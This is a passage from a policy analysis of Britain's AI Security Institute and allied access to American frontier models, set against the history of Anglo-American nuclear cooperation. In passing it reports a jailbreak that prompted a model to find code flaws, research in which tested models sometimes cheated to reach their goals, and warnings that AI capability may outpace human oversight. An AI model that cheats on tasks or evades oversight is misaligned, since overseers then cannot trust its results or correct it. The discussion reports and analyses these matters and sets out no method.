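The Guardian, however, quoted an unnamed Labour MP who thought that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States. The MP added that American companies might stop working with AISI if Britain appeared too keen on restrictions. Refusing to sign for that reason would have been subordination almost exactly as defined here. But the MP was describing a risk, and nothing published shows that ministers refused because of it. Britain also gave up little by not signing, because the declaration was not binding.

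Three days later the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That suited an American administration that opposed such work. The change affected AISI's daily work less than the announcement implied, because its testers already spent most of their time on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

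The delay to the AI bill is more serious. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers expected to publish a bill by the end of that year. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had put it off, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June ministers were also delaying because they wanted a broader bill that covered copyright, over which they were fighting musicians, authors and the House of Lords.

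The government's plan to regulate AI disappeared from the timetable after the US presidency changed hands, which suggests that British autonomy was limited. But ministers were also desperate for economic growth, and might have backed away from regulating a fast-growing industry whoever was president. If American wishes did matter, it is unclear whether ministers were protecting AISI's access, investment, or the trade deal they were then seeking. Whatever the reason, AISI still depended on the companies' goodwill in November 2026, more than two years after Labour took office.

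### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Starmer and Trump signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The deal was a memorandum of understanding, not legally binding, that covered AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. The two countries' AI institutes agreed to work together on measuring and understanding the most advanced models. Around the time of the visit, American technology companies announced investments in Britain worth about £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

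The deal gave Britain computing capacity and a written role for AISI under an American administration that had shown little interest in international work on AI safety. Britain got no right to see a particular model and no say in American rules. The deal was also weakened by a condition in its text that it would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the wider trade agreement between the two countries.

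Washington used that condition within three months. In December 2025 the press reported that American officials had suspended work on the deal because they were unhappy with British positions on trade, including food standards and the tax on digital services. Technology cooperation had become a way to press Britain on other subjects, much as the Trident sale had been in the early 1980s. But Britain still had the tax when the Americans acted, so the suspension shows that Washington was willing to apply pressure but gives little indication of whether it worked.

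### The order of 12 June 2026

The US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic describes them in its system card as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplies it only to a few trusted partners.

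The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the order by citing a reported jailbreak. Someone had asked the model to find flaws in a body of code. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same and that cybersecurity teams used them for this every day. The order covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

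British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the order had direct implications for defence, because the armed forces now used the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity. Britain had no comparable model of its own, so it depended on American models, as it does on American missiles. It had set up a £500 million fund for British developers, but the largest American companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

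Reports conflict on what the British government did next. According to The Next Web, the Telegraph reported that Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, and quoted a source close to Trump who gave this "zero chance". The government reportedly denied asking for one. Both accounts could be true if British officials pressed for their access back without proposing a special rule for Britain. The only evidence of a refusal is the unnamed source, who may have been giving an opinion rather than reporting a decision. But no public evidence suggests that Britain obtained an exemption.

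The order took up much of the discussion of AI at the G7 summit in Évian a few days later. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the financial crisis of 2008 and warned of the "model risk" that arises when essential services all rely on one provider. The governments also discussed whether Washington might treat certain allies as trusted partners, with access that other countries would not get. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days.

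Allied complaints may have helped, but the administration faced so much pressure at home that it is difficult to credit Britain with the result. American customers had lost the models too. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter arguing that the curbs made it harder to find and repair software flaws. Export lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department could use export powers against a model that people use over the internet and nobody ships abroad. Anthropic was negotiating directly with the department and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Even before the summit, insiders predicted that Trump would drop the restriction for everyone rather than make exceptions.

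Britain was not subordinate in June either, because Washington wanted nothing from it. The dispute was between the administration and Anthropic, which had been at odds for months. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, responded to the order by boasting that his department had already thrown the company out of its building. A British government could have followed American wishes on every subject and still lost access that weekend.

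### AISI misses Mythos 5.1

Britain regained fairly deep access after June. AISI's incident report shows that it was testing Mythos 5 with filters off by late July. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but AISI did not get it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times, which broke the story, found that similar American organisations had received the model.

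Anthropic did not explain the decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that the company had not connected it to AISI's July accident, and no document has emerged that does. The obvious suspicion was still that the accident had made someone in Washington or at Anthropic nervous about lending AISI another powerful hacking tool. OpenAI's behaviour counts against this, because AISI had just tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Any worry that AISI could not contain a dangerous model should have applied to GPT-6 Astra too.

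In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. The government was therefore already involved in deciding which foreigners could use the model.

Reactions in Britain and America differed. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. Byrne was speaking only for himself, but his remark shows how easily access to AI can become a bargaining point in other disputes.

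### The White House asks the companies to wait

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads. It was a request, not an order, but Anthropic appeared to be complying.

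An administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. There is some logic to this, because a model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American networks, and a government would like time to repair them before anyone else gets the model. But the models may be easier to steal from the companies than from AISI. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that leading labs could not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models.

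The same official said that the companies were American and that the arrangement "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, American agencies must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it. Outsiders could not check this, because the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

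On 22 September Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer in July, met Trump for the first time as prime minister. *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal* (Lawless, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that overran its thirty minutes, after which Trump said relations were better than under Starmer. In his speech to the United Nations on the same visit, Burnham warned about unconstrained AI. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, which he hoped to reach while Britain led the G20 group of large economies.

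The White House request seems to have come from security officials following a general rule that American agencies should go first. It is unlikely to have been a punishment for that campaign, because AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 three weeks before Burnham spoke. Trump's warmth two days before the story broke suggests that friendship between the leaders did not protect Britain, and perhaps that neither man had given the question much thought.

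How much AISI lost depends on the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. AISI can use a model on general sale like any other customer, but it loses the special versions with filters removed and the chance to report a flaw before the public can exploit it. It may get no access to a restricted model, such as Mythos 5.1, until the company and Washington agree.

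### Who reversed the decision?

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that companies could again show AISI their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for the 40 days since the model's launch.

In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, gives no reason for the reversal. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

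If the Telegraph is right, Washington stopped asking companies to make AISI wait because Britain objected, and this is the clearest example of British influence on American policy in the AI case. But a story that credits a minister with a private success often comes from people close to the minister, and the reversal has other possible explanations. American agencies may have finished testing the September models. The companies may have wanted AISI back, since its testers find flaws that they can fix at no cost to themselves. American officials could also have noticed that the larger British institute was doing work that their own had little money for.

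The administration was also becoming more willing to oversee the companies in general. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer line on international safety work. British lobbying may have worked because it reached Washington when officials were already reconsidering, roughly as it had in the test-ban negotiations. Without papers from inside the administration, nobody can tell how much Narayan contributed.

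At most, Britain regained the access it had until the summer. The companies were free to share their models but had no duty to do so. The White House could still ask them to stop again, and its earlier request had required neither a law nor a published rule.

Despite the dispute, Britain remained willing to contradict the United States in public, and in that respect, at least, it was not subordinate. Narayan was due to give a speech on 12 October, the day after the reversal became public, saying that the leading labs must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. Trump had recently presided over AI companies' signing of a self-regulation accord and thought that they should largely police themselves. A minister concerned above all with protecting AISI's access was unlikely to choose that week to contradict the president.

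### AISI's letter to Burnham

Seven weeks later, AISI's directors gave Burnham a much blunter warning. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) discussed the possibility that AI could soon build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

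Burnham read parts of the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, on 30 November. He then set out four principles for an international agreement. The transcript published by one of its members, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives them as follows:

1. Humans keep control at every level, so that AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
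2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the labs.
4. AI serves good purposes, and developers keep their models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham said his intervention came from AISI's advice and from conversations with the companies, some of which were worried themselves. He had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, was less sure that the labs would cooperate, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

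AISI contributed to British policy here by giving a prime minister who was not a specialist a technical judgement that came from neither an American agency nor a company with a product to sell. Most governments have nobody who could write such a letter from direct experience of unreleased models. Still, several companies and researchers were saying similar things in public by November, so Burnham might well have taken the same position without the letter.

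The third principle would make a version of AISI's work universal, but Burnham did not propose to make it compulsory in Britain. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The bill he promised to pass concerns the cyber defences of essential services, data centres and IT providers. Nothing in the announcement would oblige a developer to hand over a model. Ministers may fear that AISI would lose its existing access if they tried compulsion, as the Labour MP suggested in 2025. They may also doubt that a British law could achieve much against American companies, or prefer to wait for an international agreement.

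He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Britain can use the money to hire more testers and buy more computers, but an American company or the White House can still refuse it early access to an unreleased model.

### Britain takes over the G20

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit Britain will host in November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait a year for the 2027 summit, and says he wants work to start earlier.

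The G20 decides by consensus, so Burnham will need Trump's agreement. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as ABC News reports. The two governments have moved somewhat closer since. Burnham told the committee that he wanted "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", and American officials have told developers to report security incidents, which is part of his second principle. But they did so seven weeks before he announced it, so he cannot claim the idea as a British success. It will be much harder to persuade the administration to accept independent checks from inside the labs, because it wanted its own agencies to test American models before Britain's did.

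On 4 December King Charles hosted representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, published ten principles for developing AI. One principle, quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), is that humans must stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate". Attending did not commit the companies to anything enforceable. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI said the king could bring them together because of the glamour of royalty and because Britain was an early pioneer of AI and is not competing with the United States and China. Neither advantage depends on AISI seeing the next model before its release.

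## What the nuclear record implies for allies given AI access

An ally that wants early use of American AI models is asking for something like what Britain got under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, a steady supply of technology that it cannot match at home. Writers on AI access seldom seem to mention that agreement. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) comes closest, but its example is Japan, which could build a bomb quickly and has chosen not to. Britain is a better precedent for an ally that already relies on American supply, allowing for the differences between missiles and AI models.

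### Missiles and models

If Washington ended both nuclear treaties tomorrow, Britain would still have submarines, missiles and warheads, and could keep them working for some time. A prime minister could negotiate, or wait for another president. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Allies had no time to react because the models run on the company's computers. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts a fighter aircraft, which changes little after delivery, with a hosted model, whose supplier can keep changing what it does and who may use it. This control makes subordination more likely, because Washington can apply pressure in small amounts and reverse it within days. By contrast, in 1973 Kissinger could either stall over a future missile,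 which hurt Britain only slowly, or break up a partnership that the United States also valued.

The sudden loss of a widely used model would also affect far more people than a delay in missile parts. Hospitals and banks would notice the same day, so a cut-off would be more like the run on sterling in 1956 than anything that happened to Polaris. But it would also hurt Americans, as letting the pound fall would have in the 1960s. Investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review, and the companies need customers worldwide to justify that investment. Washington would damage them if it shut out a large ally for long.

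The nuclear treaties leave much to goodwill, but a president who wants to end the exchange has to do so openly. An ally using an American model usually has only a commercial contract or a non-binding memorandum. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* points out that export rules cover the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. It is hard to identify such an item when people abroad send questions to a model that never leaves the United States. American companies may be able to challenge an export order on those grounds. Their foreign customers would find it much harder to do so, and the lack of a treaty therefore also makes subordination more likely.

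Private ownership of frontier models both hinders and helps allies. The American government controlled the warhead designs it gave Britain, but an ally seeking a model needs the company to agree and the White House not to object. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (July 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. But the developers want foreign customers and testers' reports, and they can lobby in Washington. Keohane would expect a small ally to benefit from this. It should have more influence over the companies than Britain had over warhead design, but perhaps no more influence over a determined White House than Britain had. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that each company negotiates with the government alone and has little leverage once officials have singled it out.

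The most serious difference is that nobody can stockpile AI capability, a point Leicht stresses in *Import Imperatives*. A missile bought ten years ago still deters, but a model that was the best available two years ago may do little to protect a bank from an attack that uses a newer one. Running American models in a data centre at home does not solve this. According to Tech Policy Press's *Britain doesn't need a $1 trillion company*, Americans keep control of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the timing of updates and the safety rules under OpenAI's Stargate UK project.

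An ally will need a new model every few months, whereas Britain has bought strategic missiles only a few times in sixty years. Washington got its concessions on Diego Garcia and the assault ships while Britain was buying Trident. More frequent purchases give Washington more chances to ask for something in return, which makes subordination more likely.

However, AI buyers have other suppliers, which Britain never had for strategic missiles. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 could compete with the latest American models in July 2026, and its developer promised to let anyone with the hardware run it. In *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the United States should win allies as customers before China can make a credible offer. Cut-offs also encourage allies to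 build substitutes, as Britain did when it built its own bomb after Congress shut it out in 1946. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 AI projects.

These alternatives make subordination less likely while they remain available. But Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). If Washington asked allies to restrict them too, it would control both their main supply and their fallback.

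### Four things an ally might want a say in

Britain's voice in nuclear matters varied a great deal with the subject, and an ally's voice in AI probably will too.

| Subject | Closest nuclear case | What Britain obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Test standards | Drafting the test-ban treaties, 1962 | An early draft and a chance to comment |
| Release decisions | American atmospheric tests, 1962 | A disarmament initiative, but no power to stop the tests |
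| Military use | American bomber bases in England, 1952 | A joint decision, for those bases only |
| International rules | The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A new approach to Khrushchev |

Test standards are the easiest of these to influence. British comments were useful in 1962 because the Americans were still drafting, and today nobody has settled what a proper test of a frontier model requires. RUSI notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term. Under an American executive order of 2 June 2026, a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview. An institute that has tested many models can offer a ready-made definition, and the partnership AISI announced with its American counterpart in 2024 gives Britain a way to do so. But after scientists agreed in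 1958 on how to detect nuclear tests, their governments still argued for years over inspections. Good test standards might likewise leave open what happens when a model fails.

The nuclear record is less encouraging about release decisions. Even when Britain could have withheld Christmas Island, it promised in advance not to stand in the way. An ally can expect a hearing, and perhaps a concession on another subject. But Washington has shown that it can slow a release. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview at the US government's request, Chicago Policy Review reports. An ally that wants a delay may therefore do better to persuade American officials than the company.

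The 1952 understanding suggests that an ally might share decisions about military AI systems operating from its own territory, but not about others. Britain is already tying itself more closely to American practice. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a new partnership between the two defence ministries to develop AI systems that work together at sea and in the air. British weapons that depend on an American model could need American consent, as RAF bombers with American warheads did in 1958. An ally should not expect much control over what American forces do with AI, since an ally that only rents a model has a weaker claim than its developer. After Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Washington labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

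Early access to frontier AI might not matter much in negotiations on international rules. Macmillan revived the test-ban talks without using warhead sharing as an argument, and he also needed a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. The equivalent today would be China, which has proposed its own international AI organisation. But Britain had a seat at the Geneva talks because it had tested bombs. An ally without a frontier developer would have to earn its seat another way, perhaps through its AI testers.

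### A tester finds a serious danger

Suppose an American company plans to release a model on 1 November. On 1 October it gives an allied government's institute a copy without filters. Within a week the testers find that the model can break into water companies' control systems with almost no expert help, and that the public version's filters stop most such attempts but not all. The ally wants the release postponed by eight weeks so that water companies can repair the flaws. The company would rather improve its filters and launch on time. The White House is worried about a Chinese rival due in December.

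With access alone, the ally can send the company a report. The company will probably improve its filters, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after similar reports in 2025, but it has no duty to wait. The ally can also give its evidence to American officials, who may be reviewing the same model. Kerry writes that the administration's voluntary review period shrank in negotiation from 90 days to 30, so the evidence would have to arrive early. The ally can warn its own water companies if the AI company permits it. It could also publish its evidence, but it might then lose access to the next model and show attackers where to look.

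If the two governments have promised to consult before the release of a dangerous model, the ally can insist that someone senior hears its case. How much this helps depends on the wording. Truman's promise to consult Attlee was weakened overnight to a wish to keep him informed, and Reagan asked for Thatcher's views on Grenada only hours before he decided. A useful clause would set a minimum period before release, perhaps 14 days, and name an official who must answer the ally's evidence in writing. It would help most if some American officials already wanted a delay, because they could cite the agreement, much as Shultz used Thatcher's four points. A president who had made up his mind could still listen and go ahead. Washington might also want the ally to promise in exchange to accept the final decision, as Britain did over Christmas Island.

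The ally's position improves if it has something Washington needs. Chicago Policy Review lists the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, the Taiwanese factories that make them, and Gulf money and energy. An ally with such an asset could hint that an export licence might take longer than usual. The hint might work, because eight weeks would hurt Washington less than a shortage of chip-making equipment. But the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to replace it, so the ally could probably use the threat only once or twice. The ally would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Macmillan gave up this kind of leverage at Nassau when he told Kennedy that the Americans could keep their submarine base at Holy Loch whatever happened.

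A large ally could instead ban sales of the model at home until the repairs were done. Like the joint decision over the bases, this would be a real veto, but only within the ally's own territory. Attackers elsewhere could still use the model against the ally's water companies.

If the ally had a comparable model of its own, that would solve part of its problem. It could use the model to find and repair the flaws before 1 November, and could argue with Washington without fear of losing access. It still could not make an American company wait, just as de Gaulle's bomb did not enable him to stop American tests. But the ally could offer to hold back its next model if the Americans held back theirs. Britain could join the 1958 test moratorium as a full party because it had tests of its own to give up. The offer would matter only if the ally's model were nearly as good as the American one, and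 the Americans might then suspect the ally of exaggerating the danger to help its own developer catch up.

Whatever other advantages it has, the ally will do best if it asks for a short delay with a fixed end and finds American officials who already have doubts. British prime ministers had help from such officials inside the administration in 1963 and 1984.

### Securing access by treaty

In their University of Surrey paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend access guarantees between governments, because a commercial contract cannot bind Washington. They also urge Britain to run frontier models locally, out of reach of a "foreign kill switch". In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed "trusted partner" access that would have helped them strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US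 AI models* (2026). War on the Rocks has published a narrower proposal to give Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, the research agreements that American industry gets under Genesis, a US government programme.

No government appears to have published a draft treaty on allied access to frontier AI. The closest equivalent is a set of terms in Chicago Policy Review. Under those terms, an agreement would state what determines the level of capability an ally receives, when Washington may restrict it, and what protects the ally from abruptly losing access. It would treat the use of a hosted model separately from the transfer of its weights. In return, allies would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit what they pass on to others.

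Even if Washington insisted on an exception for national security, a treaty could at least require a notice period and a published reason, giving allies time to dispute a cut-off instead of losing access overnight. The exception could allow another order like the one in June, which was a national security measure. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again even after lifting that order, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But the 1958 agreement contains a similar exception and has lasted through several bad quarrels.

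Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) object in *Access is Not Safety* that secure access gives an ally no say in how a company trains and oversees its models or how fast it develops new ones. A treaty would therefore protect an ally from some kinds of subordination without giving it much influence, which is roughly what the nuclear treaties did for Britain.

Leicht would rely more on a spread of contracts than on one guarantee. A government should make it easy to switch between developers to avoid rising prices, and should buy from data centres in several countries if a supplier might divert scarce computing power to other customers. It should also prepare for a complete cut-off by keeping secure computers for defence and having a less capable model available from a close ally. Leicht admits that no country can remove the risk of a complete cut-off without paying for a wartime system in peacetime.

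### Building at home

BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, argues in *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) for a frontier model built and hosted entirely in Britain, so that the country could still use advanced AI in the worst case. BAE has an interest in this argument because it is one of the firms planning such a model. But UK Sovereign AI's *24 months* likewise compares the importance of access to advanced AI with that of energy or ammunition.

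The nuclear record offers some support for allies building their own models. Britain's own weapons programme gained it access to American designs in 1958, and an ally with a good model might get better terms today. But Congress required "substantial progress", and a model far behind the best would give Washington little reason to trade. The costs of AI are also very different from those of nuclear weapons. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible.

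Leicht's warning about second-rate national models is more worrying, because such projects fail slowly. Ministers who have spent several hundred million pounds on one will want to give it another year, and may make hospitals and civil servants use it in the meantime.

Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a cheaper version called "AI latency". European countries would not build a frontier model now, but would keep the staff, data and computers to produce a good enough one in a crisis. They would practise by adapting open models, and agree beforehand which events, such as a sudden export ban, would trigger the full effort. This seems sensible as insurance, but the nuclear comparison makes it look more reliable than it is. A bomb that Japan built in a hurry would still work, whereas a hastily built model might not be good enough to defend against an attacker using a better one.

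### Pooling effort

Middle powers might be able to develop frontier AI by pooling their money, since none can afford it alone. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest starting with a few countries, each contributing what it has. Sweden, for instance, could supply low-carbon electricity and researchers. New methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so the partners would not need one enormous site. They would share the finished models and the decisions about training and control. Leicht has doubts about national projects, but he also thinks allied democracies should try a joint one. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives his cost estimate of about $500 billion over four years.

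Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that pooling does not create chips. Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI computing capacity, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work for the largest models. The politics may be harder, because partners in a joint laboratory would have to agree on when to release a model, or when to stop. The multilateral nuclear force of the 1960s is a discouraging precedent, since Britain stalled on it and France would not join.

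Privileged access could keep a country out of such a pool. If Washington limits what allies may pass on, as Chicago Policy Review recommends, the ally with the best access will have the most to lose by working with its neighbours. Britain faced this problem in 1962, when the cabinet gave up selling submarine parts to France in order to protect its partnership with the United States.

Pooling can also start with something smaller than a frontier model. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain fund open-source work with European and Commonwealth partners, and RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a British-Canadian partnership to deploy existing AI. IPPR's *Locked in* argues that Britain probably cannot control a vital part of the AI supply chain alone, but that a group of middle powers could become indispensable.

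*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States lead a joint project with its allies to train frontier models. Countries without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Allies would have a place inside the project, but Britain also had a place inside the wartime bomb project, and Congress shut Britain out a year after the bomb worked.

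### Relying on testers and diplomacy

Some advice builds on what Britain already does well. Chatham House's July article argues that what AI models do matters more than who may have them, the question that preoccupies Washington and Beijing. It thinks AISI's technical credibility lets Britain bring attention back to how models behave. AISI had just published research in which every model it tested, wherever it came from, sometimes cheated to reach its goal. Kerry wants Washington to review leading models jointly with its G7 partners and the international network of safety institutes. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that excluding allied institutes weakens the evidence that every government would need in a shared crisis.

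Testing AI models is the cheapest course and the one most like Britain's successes in the test-ban talks, but testers need access to models. Experts cited by PoliticsHome think Britain will need "a bigger stick" to get a seat at the table with the United States and China. AISI can test open models such as Kimi K3 without permission, which gives it some independence, but once a model's weights are public it is too late to ask the developer to delay release.
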